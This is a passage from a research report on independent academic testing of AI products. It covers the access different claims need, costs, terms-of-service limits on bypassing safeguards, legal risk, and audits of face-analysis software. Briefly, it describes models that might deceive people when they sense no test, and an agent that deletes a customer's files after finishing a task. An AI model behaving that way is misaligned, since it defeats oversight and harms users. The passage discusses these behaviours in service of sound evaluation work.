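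These arguments come from a fairly small group of people. Casper helped write the access taxonomy, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, helped write the 2024 paper. Apollo would also benefit from the access it recommends. Their evidence may still be sound, but their agreement deserves less weight than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

Researchers have nonetheless found many product failures with black-box access alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence of how a system behaves in practice. For some failures it is the best kind of access. The crisis banner, for example, was a feature of ChatGPT Health, and a researcher with only the underlying model's activations might never have known whether users saw it. Tests that use deep access to a model can even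 be misleading about a product if the tester leaves out the filters and instructions around the model.

But these successes don't refute Casper or Apollo, because a list of failures found with black-box access can't show how many such access missed. The two sides are also mostly addressing different questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether a product could fail a patient, which one clear failure was enough to show. Apollo asks whether a model would deceive people when it detects no sign of being checked. A test that finds no deception is very weak evidence on that question unless testers can detect or control the model's awareness of the test.

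The access a tester needs therefore follows from the claim:

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The product can fail in this way | An ordinary account and saved answers |
| The product fails at a certain rate | The same, plus realistic prompts, many repeats and a fixed version |
| The company has fixed a failure | The old and new versions, tested with the same method |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning, the company's own results and at least four weeks |
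| The safeguards will stop misuse | The model with and without its filters, and details of how they work |
| The model won't deceive people outside tests | Raw reasoning, internal states and records of real use, and even then the answer will be uncertain |
| The model fails for a particular reason | Internal states, and sometimes the training data |

Output probabilities would help with the second claim if the failure has a predictable form, such as a wrong letter in a multiple-choice test. Researchers would still need to sample repeatedly for a failure that can take many forms.

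In most academic stress-testing, researchers make one of the first three claims. A company would therefore help the most researchers by keeping dated versions of its products, including their prompts and filters, available for a few years. White-box access would help fewer researchers, but it is worth the extra security it requires for claims that nobody can settle just by asking the model questions.

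## What testing costs in compute, money and time

Keeping old versions available would let researchers repeat a test, but someone would still have to pay for the repeats. An academic team may need money for queries to commercial models, computing power to run or alter open-weight models, and people to write the cases and grade the answers. In many academic tests, the queries cost much less than the labor.

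### What queries cost

Companies charge for each token a model reads and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

*Uncovering the Tells* (2026), an audit of whether models had seen test questions during training, is an ordinary example. The researchers sent Claude Opus 4.5 about 8.31 million tokens and received 1.28 million back. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input cost $41.57 and the output $32.02. The total of $73.59 was more than half the bill for all five models tested.

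Short answers from small models cost far less. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether a sad personal story would sway a model supposed to apply fixed rules to loans, grade appeals and medical triage. Chun and Elkins collected 16,564 answers from eight models in about nine hours for $5.35, and found almost no effect. They spent half of that money on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and none on a flagship. Their ten experiments cost about $65 in total.

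The choice of model can affect the cost of testing more than the number of questions does. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tested how often models recommend software packages that don't exist, estimates the cost of nearly 40,000 answers at $11 for DeepSeek V3.2 and $427 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier versions of the paper gave a total about $300 lower.

Tests of AI agents are much more expensive because an agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, one pass over GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents.

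| Source of the figure | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | 16,564 short answers from eight mostly small models | $5.35 |
| *Uncovering the Tells* | Checks of five models for leaked test questions | At most $133 |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | 199,840 answers from five commercial models | About $1,160 |
| Shi and colleagues | One model's single pass over 500 programming tasks | $715 to $935 |
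| Shi and colleagues | One model's single pass over 517 programming tasks with images | $641 to $2,270 |
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | 242 agent runs, each covering a whole benchmark | About $46,000 |

Even expensive agent tests often give imprecise results, because most benchmarks on that leaderboard run each task only once. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) takes the agents with the best accuracy for their cost and compares each one with the next most expensive. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

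Shi and colleagues save money by stopping an agent once its behavior makes the outcome predictable. On the 500 programming tasks, this removed 26 percent of the steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. Stopping early suits comparisons of average performance better than stress tests. An agent that finishes the job and then deletes a customer's files would count as a success if the test stopped before the deletion.

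### Why cheaper AI doesn't always mean cheaper tests

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on those tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

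Token prices can fall while the best models become more expensive to use, because those models are larger and write much more reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a better answer takes 100 times as many tokens, the answer costs ten times as much. The exact rates are uncertain. In the programming data, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from a price increase to a 32-fold annual fall, and only five to seven models held the record on each test.

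Falling prices help academics who stress-test specific products less than they help users who can switch models. Gundlach and colleagues found that companies rarely change the price of an existing commercial model. Most of the saving comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model that scores as well as the old one. A hospital can make that switch, but a researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice has to test ChatGPT.

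List prices in 2026 have moved in both directions. In September 2025, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million of output, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. *DuoCook* (2026) lists these prices for October 2026:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 |
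| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 |

The price of Anthropic's Opus model had fallen by two-thirds, while Google's budget model cost three to six times as much as the older one. Some models cost far more than these. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a mathematics project, lists GPT-5.4 Pro at $180 per million output tokens. At that rate, the project's 131 recorded answers would have cost about $1,246, or $9.50 each, but the researchers used personal subscriptions.

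The price of a whole task also depends on how much the model writes and how often the agent calls it. In *DuoCook*, a cooking game that tests planning and teamwork, one episode cost between $0.17 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and $5.41 with GPT-6 Astra.

### The price of ruling out a rare failure

Showing that a failure is rare takes many good answers. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and a researcher runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean run is:

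(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n trials, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, a researcher needs 300,000 trials without a failure.

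The cost of those trials varies widely with the kind of test. The first row of this table uses the average price Chun and Elkins paid, and the other two use illustrative prices for a long chatbot conversation and an agent task.

| Kind of trial | Cost each | To rule out more than 1 in 100 | More than 1 in 1,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer from a cheap model | $0.0003 | $0.10 | $1 | $97 |
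| Long conversation | $0.05 | $15 | $150 | $15,000 |
| Agent task | $5 | $1,500 | $15,000 | $1.5 million |

A university lab could afford almost everything in the first two rows, and a small grant might cover the first agent test. The last agent test would cost more than many entire research projects. Academics can therefore do much to measure how often rare failures occur in chatbots, but with agents they will mostly be limited to finding failures rather than measuring how often they occur.

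If the model fails once, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the researcher would need roughly 474,000 trials to support the same claim that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 100,000.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated versions of the same case are not. The Mount Sinai team saw no under-triage in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies. If all 128 were independent, the upper bound on the under-triage rate would be about 2.3 percent. But if the 32 answers about each emergency always succeeded or failed together, the team would in effect have only four trials, and the bound would be 53 percent. The right bound lies between the two, and the team could lower it more by writing new emergencies than by rerunning the old ones.

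The bound also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Testers who focus on difficult cases will usually find failures sooner, but the failure rate in those cases will probably be higher than in ordinary use.

### People cost more than queries

Expert review can cost far more than generating the answers being reviewed. If three physicians each read 1,000 chatbot answers and spend two minutes on each, the review takes 100 hours. At $100 an hour, roughly what OpenAI paid its outside experts before GPT-4's launch, that costs $10,000, while generating the answers might cost $50.

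Researchers can reduce this expense by making answers easy for software to grade. Chun and Elkins had models choose between fixed options, such as "approve" and "deny", and wrote rules that left only one right choice. The two could then check the answer key for all nine main scenarios themselves. However, the ChatGPT Health replications showed that a fixed format can change how often a model appears to fail.

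Human grading is impractical for very large tests. One person would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to read 300,000 answers at two minutes each. An AI grader could do it in days, but its errors might outnumber the real failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, the 300,000 answers would include about three failures. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 good answer in 1,000 would add 300 false alarms.

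People can check 303 flagged answers in about ten hours. Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody reads the answers that the grader passes. If the grader catches only 80 percent of failures, the bound after a clean run rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), and the team needs 375,000 trials instead of 300,000 to reach the same bound. The team also has to find many failures, and have people confirm them, before it can estimate that 80 percent.

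### Running open-weight models

Open-weight models are free to download, but large ones need expensive hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The chips common in research clusters hold 80 gigabytes, so answering even a simple question takes two of them. Fine-tuning every parameter with the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, enough to fill 14 of these chips. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far fewer.

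A team that only wants a model's answers can pay a hosting service by the token. Chun and Elkins got 1,760 answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 for ten cents. But nearly a fifth of their requests to that model produced no valid answer, and they had to drop a planned test of two other open-weight models because the hosting service no longer offered them. Renting can bring back the problem of disappearing versions. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even with a downloaded copy, differences in hardware and software can change the results.

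### How far behind are academic tests?

Limited budgets could push researchers toward older or cheaper models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in academic papers trail the best ones. They searched a research index for papers published between January 2022 and early April 2026 and used a DeepSeek model to pick out 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks. The sample is broader than stress tests, since most of the papers measured ability.

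They scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each of the 12,668 papers they could score, they calculated:

gap = score of the best public model at the time of testing − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening by about 4 points a year. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model used was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of those papers specified GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the rest listed only "ChatGPT", so some may have used a newer version.

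The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five papers with readable full text included a testing date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a testing date and a scorable model, the median was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers were much more likely to report a date than researchers who tested coding.

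The comparison uses the models available when the researchers ran their tests, so publication delay cannot explain the gap in papers that give a testing date. The delay makes the results even older by the time anyone reads them. In papers that give no testing date, some of the apparent gap could come from a wrong guess about when the tests were run.

The study can't separate the possible causes. Researchers may have lacked money or access, chosen a model when they planned the project and never changed it, or deliberately tested a free product that many people use. Gringras and Salahshoor consider cost and access plausible explanations but do not estimate how much either contributes.

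The price of queries is probably only a small part of why researchers run simple tests on older models. Asking Claude Opus 5 500 questions, with 500 tokens per question and per answer, would cost $7.50. If the answers were ten times as long, it would cost about $64. Cost is a more convincing explanation for agent tests, or for teams that cannot easily pay a foreign company by credit card. A funder could test this by giving query budgets to a random half of its applicants and seeing whether they chose newer models than the other half.

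Testing an old model can be reasonable, especially if patients or students still use it, but the conclusions have to be limited to the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that in 52.5 percent of abstracts, researchers drew a conclusion about AI in general after testing only particular models. They recommend that researchers report the exact model version and settings, and that funders pay for access to current models.

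### Public computing for researchers

Governments already fund some shared computing, which helps researchers with hardware more than with the cost of querying commercial models. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers time on public supercomputers and credits donated by companies. The foundation also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, which runs large open-weight models on shared machines so that a researcher with a laptop can inspect and change their internal states remotely. European researchers tested a similar service, eDIF, in a small pilot in 2025.

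Such a service could save a lab from buying 14 chips for an experiment that lasts an afternoon. It can't provide access to the weights of Claude or Gemini, which the companies keep private, and it doesn't pay physicians to grade answers. To help the teams with the least money, a public fund for stress-testing would have to cover computing, access to closed models and expert grading.

### Researchers outside rich countries

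Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. The same test can also cost more in an African language, because companies charge by the token and models often split languages with little online text into more tokens. If the prompts took twice as many tokens in Kiswahili as in English, the $15,000 chatbot test would cost $30,000. Prices are usually in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can reduce what a grant buys before testing begins.

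Some good work needs little hardware. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In one, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used about 20 hours on high-end chips to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. In another, South African universities tested language models on tweets using their own machines and some paid cloud services. They had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited the project's size.

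Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a team in Barcelona designed and ran on a single consumer-grade chip. The hospitals could have afforded the chip, so Adan and colleagues attribute the hospitals' limited role to a lack of expertise, institutional support and authority over the study.

International tests divide the work in a similar way. Singapore and the United Kingdom ran models in all three of the government institutes' published joint exercises. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Canada is a wealthy country, which suggests that national income is only part of the explanation. The records do not show whether either country chose its role.

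How the work is divided can affect the quality of the results. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, automated graders disagreed with people most often on answers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognize the automated graders' errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore had supplied the grading instructions and ran the tests that used them.

Funding one project at a time makes it hard to build on earlier experience. Every African project that relied on outside computing or model access faced a time limit, because grants and company credits run out and joint exercises end. IrokoBench, a benchmark for 17 African languages, drew on five separate sources of support. When the money runs out, a team may lose its trained staff and be unable to check whether the next version of a model has the same failures.

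Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year funding, dedicated computing and local control over what to test. They found no African project that combined its own computing with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but public records don't show that it has its own computing.

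## Do company rules and the law keep academics out?

A lab that can afford to test a current model still has to accept the company's terms of service before it sends a prompt. Those terms are a contract, and the lab breaks it if it uses the model in a way the usage policy prohibits.

### What the rules prohibit

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the rules of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Most of these companies prohibited common kinds of stress-testing, such as looking for ways around a model's safeguards. Some rules could also discourage research on copyright. Midjourney warned users that if their deliberate infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Under its Llama 2 license, Meta could withdraw the model from anyone who used its outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

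OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still restrict bypassing safeguards. SpaceXSI is the SpaceX company that now runs xAI's chatbot, Grok.

| Company | What testers may not do | How they might get permission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Unsolicited safety testing" or getting around safeguards | A case-by-case exception for a specific partner |
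| Anthropic | Deliberately bypass safeguards, including by jailbreaking | Prior authorization |
| Google | Get around safety filters or abuse protections | A possible exception for educational or scientific work |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or getting around safeguards | A place on an official red team, or written consent |

These bans serve a legitimate purpose because they let a company close an abusive account without first proving that someone was harmed, even though they won't stop a determined criminal. Unfortunately, they also apply to an honest tester who tries the same thing.

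Google's exception is the most generous as written, but its policy gives no way to apply for one. Google described the exception as new language in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, but said the update did not change how it enforces the rules. SpaceXSI's current policy asks testers for written consent, which is slightly more formal than the "official blessing" in an earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*.

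OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the broadest restriction, and the policy does not define the term. Read literally, the ban would cover a study like Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health. The phrase appears in a list of threats to people's safety, shortly after weapons and cyberattacks, so OpenAI may have riskier tests in mind. The same policy allows research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its other limits. OpenAI seems very unlikely to close an account over questions about invented patients, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

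Under the version that took effect on November 20, 2026, nobody may use the models' answers to help train a competing model, even if the answers came from an evaluation. A team that publishes its data so that others can check it isn't training a competitor, but someone else could download the data and use it to train one. A cautious university lawyer might therefore want to restrict access to the data, which would be a loss, as the replications of the Mount Sinai study showed.

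OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals outside Europe, discourage large studies of the product that most people use. They prohibit extracting answers automatically and bar users from sharing an account. Typing in 960 prompts by hand, at one minute each, is feasible at 16 hours, but 10,000 would take about a month of full-time work. The API is made for automated use, but it leaves out some of the instructions and filters that ChatGPT users encounter.

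Other clauses were written with quite different activities in mind. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found several that could catch academic work:

- Anthropic bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This could affect research on how well a model reads a user's mood.
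- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict making people believe they are talking to a human. Some psychology experiments depend on exactly that.
- OpenAI requires its approval for national security uses. Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting a review, which could be a problem for labs with military funding.

Many of these studies use a model as a research tool rather than testing it for failures. The clauses matter less for the typical stress test, which uses invented patients or job applicants and deceives nobody. But a lab that compares five chatbots has to check five sets of rules, and recheck them whenever a company changes them. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modeled on academic licenses for commercial software, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

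### Blocked requests and verified users

A tester who follows all the rules may still get no answer. Anthropic says its real-time safeguards may block a request even if the user has done nothing wrong. A block counts as a result in a test of the product, because it shows what an ordinary user would experience, but it leaves a gap in the data in a test of the underlying model.

Suppose a team sends 1,000 requests, the company's filter blocks 300, and the model gives harmful answers to 35 of the other 700. Users sending the same requests would see a harmful answer 3.5 percent of the time. Without the filter, the rate could be anywhere from 3.5 percent, if the model would have handled all 300 blocked requests safely, to 33.5 percent, if it would have given a harmful answer to every one. Sending more requests of the same kind would not narrow that range.

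Hidden limits are worse for testing than visible blocks because a researcher may not realize that an answer is being withheld and may mistake the limit for a lack of ability. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes a policy that would have covertly limited the use of Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. Similarly, if a product quietly passed sensitive requests to a weaker model, a tester could blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes.

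Anthropic lets some professionals apply for adjusted safeguards through programs such as the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria. These could help a university security lab whose legitimate requests keep setting off the filters. They are less useful to a psychiatrist who wants to know how Claude responds to a suicidal teenager, because neither program covers that subject. Verification also changes what the researcher is testing. A biologist with adjusted safeguards may learn more about the model, but would need a second, ordinary account to find out what the public gets.

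### Losing the account

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so readers cannot judge whether a particular suspension was fair. Without refunds, repeated suspensions could cost someone hundreds of dollars. A company could also block the person's credit card and email address, which sometimes made it hard to open a new account.

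Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their rules, and only 2 gave users any justification when they took action. OpenAI now lists its grounds for suspension and lets users appeal. Anthropic says it may warn, suspend or ban users it suspects of a violation, or slow their access.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, including API users, are more detailed. If SpaceXSI reasonably believes that a customer has broken the rules, it can block individual prompts or answers without notice. Before suspending the account, it must usually give the customer at least two business days to fix the problem, except in cases of urgent security risks, illegal activity or repeated serious violations. The customer still owes fees during a suspension. SpaceXSI can also end the contract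 for any reason with 30 days' notice, which would give researchers time to save their data but could cut a six-month study short. It must then refund any unused prepaid fees.

No one knows how often AI companies ban academics by mistake. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. The total does not show how many belonged to researchers. If 1 ban in 10,000 hit an honest researcher by mistake, that would be 145 people in six months, many more than anyone has documented. The true share could be far smaller. Companies could help by counting how many suspended users say they were doing research, and how many of those get their accounts back.

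### Asking for permission

In early 2024, four of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues reviewed had researcher access programs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere. These programs mainly provide financial support or deeper access. OpenAI's, for example, offered up to $1,000 in API credits in 2025. At mid-2026 prices, that would pay for about eight runs of the GAIA agent benchmark with GPT-5.5.

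Free credits do not exempt a researcher from the usage policy. OpenAI may grant an exception after considering who is asking, what they plan to do, what safeguards they have and how they will comply. The exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. This suits a hospital with a fixed project better than a red team, which often finds its most interesting question halfway through the work and might then need a new exception.

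OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company also invites researchers to apply for occasional private bounty campaigns that accept jailbreaks related to specific dangers, such as biological risks.

The charge of favoritism in access programs is based on researchers' impressions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that applications could also have gone unanswered because companies had large backlogs and few people to read them. A company could largely settle the question by publishing how many people applied, how many it accepted and how many of those accepted already knew its staff.

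The safe harbor proposal suggests letting universities decide who gets access, but this would also require a company's cooperation. For example, a university would need OpenAI's approval to run a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also prohibits customers from transferring API keys.

Yet leading developers pledged, in voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well 16 companies had kept their commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. For this pledge, they gave one point for offering bounties, contests or prizes, and another for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty program.

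The average was 34.4 percent, or 11 of a possible 32 points, compared with 53 percent for all eight commitments. Eight companies got no points, so three must have earned both points and five earned one.

This is a poor result, but it is weak evidence that academics were kept out. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof, and some companies may have had private programs. The group also included companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business is not selling general-purpose models. Scoring involved judgment too, and the two raters initially agreed on 75.6 percent of scores across the whole study. Two of the paper's four authors had helped write the safe harbor proposal, though they published the reason for every score so that others could check it.

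The scores may even be too high from an academic's point of view. A company could earn both points by paying for reports of security flaws, yet still ban people who tested its chatbot for racism. Wang and colleagues measured whether companies invited reports, not whether researchers were free to do the testing behind them.

### What the law adds

OpenAI could bring three kinds of legal claim against a doctoral student in California who looks for ways around ChatGPT's safeguards without permission, reports what she finds and publishes a paper.

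OpenAI's most straightforward legal claim against a researcher who breaks its terms is breach of contract, because she agreed to them. To win substantial damages, OpenAI would normally have to show that she caused a loss, which is difficult if she only asked a chatbot questions. Under the consumer terms, most disputes go to a private arbitrator, but OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

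Where the law allows, the same contract limits OpenAI's liability to $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. If OpenAI suspended her by mistake and she lost a semester's work, she might recover only her subscription fees. An organization that accepts the terms also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if its use of the service leads someone else to sue OpenAI. This gives a university a reason to be cautious about approving her project.

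A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be less certain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not violated the Act by searching a license-plate database for a forbidden purpose, because he was entitled to use it. The student also had a valid account, but OpenAI could argue that a safeguard closed off part of the system and that she broke into it. The Court did not decide whether limits that exist only in a contract count as limits on access under the Act.

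The third possible claim is that she got around a technical lock on copyrighted material, which Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits. It is unclear whether a chatbot's safeguards are that kind of lock. In 2023, a petitioner asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. The Office recommended against it in October 2024, concluding that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms and that an exemption would not remove them.

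The Office's reasoning is frustrating for researchers but partly reassuring, because if the Office is right, copyright law is a smaller obstacle than companies' power to close accounts. But the Office did not declare such research legal, so a lab with cautious lawyers is no better off. The government considers new exemptions every three years, and the next decisions are due in 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what academics want. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access for testing models after release. This promise should cover closing an evaluator's account as well as filing a lawsuit. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not disrupting the service, not misusing private data and following the company's disclosure procedure.

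The protection still applies only to models that pose systemic risks and to evaluators whom the company has accepted, so a professor with an ordinary account can't count on it. Europe also has rules on researchers' access to social media data, but Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear whether these cover language models.

### How much research do the rules prevent?

The rules clearly let companies stop a great deal of testing, but there is little evidence on whether researchers abandon many projects because of them. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations and a few suspensions. Davidson and colleagues analyzed the companies' documents and recommended interviewing affected researchers as a next step. Neither team counted the projects that researchers had dropped or changed. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies "often" block safety research through their terms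 or by suspending people. They were right about the terms, but nobody had shown that suspensions were frequent.

Researchers' choice of models gives some indirect but mixed evidence on whether the risk of account bans deters them. In early 2024, most red teaming that Longpre and colleagues knew of involved Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's. Researchers could run Llama on their own computers, where no company could suspend them. They may have chosen it to avoid account bans, or because it was free and let them see inside the model. But researchers also tested OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI could close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to OpenAI's lax enforcement.

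The rules do not stop everyone. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, bypassed safeguards on some of the models in their study of memorized books and still published it. Teams from well-known universities may feel safer doing this than a student working alone. Published papers also give no information about people who never started such work.

None of the cases that Longpre and colleagues describe is a lawsuit against an academic for testing an AI model. Even if there has never been one, the legal threat could still do harm, because a researcher who stops after a warning letter leaves no court record. Companies also rarely need to sue, since they can quickly close a researcher's account. Still, the longer companies go without suing anyone, the more reasonable it is for researchers to worry more about losing their accounts than about being sued.

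The evidence suggests that the rules affect which tests academics run more than whether they test at all. A study of medical advice or hiring bias usually needs no tricks and carries little risk. Testing whether safeguards withstand a determined attacker, however, breaks the rules at all four companies unless the researcher has permission. Independence matters most for these tests, because a company's claims about its safeguards are difficult to check any other way.

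A good survey would ask researchers which projects they had planned, changed or dropped in the past two years, and why. It would have to include people who had left the field and people who had never applied for an account. It should also ask about money and time, since someone who gives up on a project often has several reasons.

Researchers could also study what happened after a company relaxed its rules, such as when OpenAI promised safe harbor for research on its models in 2024. Suppose the number of papers stress-testing OpenAI's models rose from 200 to 300 in the following year, while the number testing models from companies that made no such promise rose from 100 to 140. If OpenAI's number had also grown by 40 percent, it would have reached 280, so the promise might account for the other 20 papers. OpenAI could also have released a more popular model that year, or few researchers might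 have heard about the promise. Asking the researchers who wrote the papers whether they knew about the promise before they began would help separate these explanations.

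## Has outside testing made models safer?

Even when companies let academics test a model, finding a flaw protects users only if five things follow. The researchers must report the flaw, the company must accept that it is a flaw, fix it and keep it fixed, and fewer people must come to harm as a result. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, only about a third of discoveries would lead to less harm (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

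The best evidence that companies fix what outsiders report comes from face-analysis software, several years before ChatGPT.

### Face-analysis companies, named and unnamed

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photo. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The audit, Gender Shades, used photos of parliamentarians with a fairly even mix of women and men and of lighter and darker skin. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies an anonymized version of the paper in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

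In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photos through the three products again in August 2018. They also tested products from two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. In this table, the gap is the highest error rate for any group minus the lowest.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
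|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced theirs. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products already made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve.

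The comparison with Amazon and Kairos helps rule out the possibility that all face-analysis software was improving at the same rate. Its main weakness is that nobody had tested those two products on these photos in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini could not measure how much they had changed. But Amazon is unlikely to have improved as much as even IBM, which improved least, roughly halving its error rate for darker-skinned women. If Amazon had also halved its rate to reach 31.4 percent, it would have started at about 63 percent, worse than chance. By the same calculation, Kairos would have started at 45 percent, worse than any of the named companies.

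The companies were not assigned at random, so other differences between them could matter. There were also only five companies, and Buolamwini had a personal stake in showing that her earlier audit had worked. Even so, the timing, the companies' own announcements and the comparison between companies make it likely that the audit caused much of the improvement.

An outside retest was useful for checking IBM's account of its own progress. The company reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident.

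### Did the improvement last?

A company could do well on a retest by tuning its product to the original photos. For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested products on new photos of 80 celebrities in October 2019. Microsoft's gap on the same task was 0.25 points, so its improvement had lasted and was not limited to the photos of parliamentarians. Amazon's gap was 0.5 points. By then, Raji and Buolamwini had named Amazon too, and the company had released a new version. Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered, had a gap of 19.1 points.

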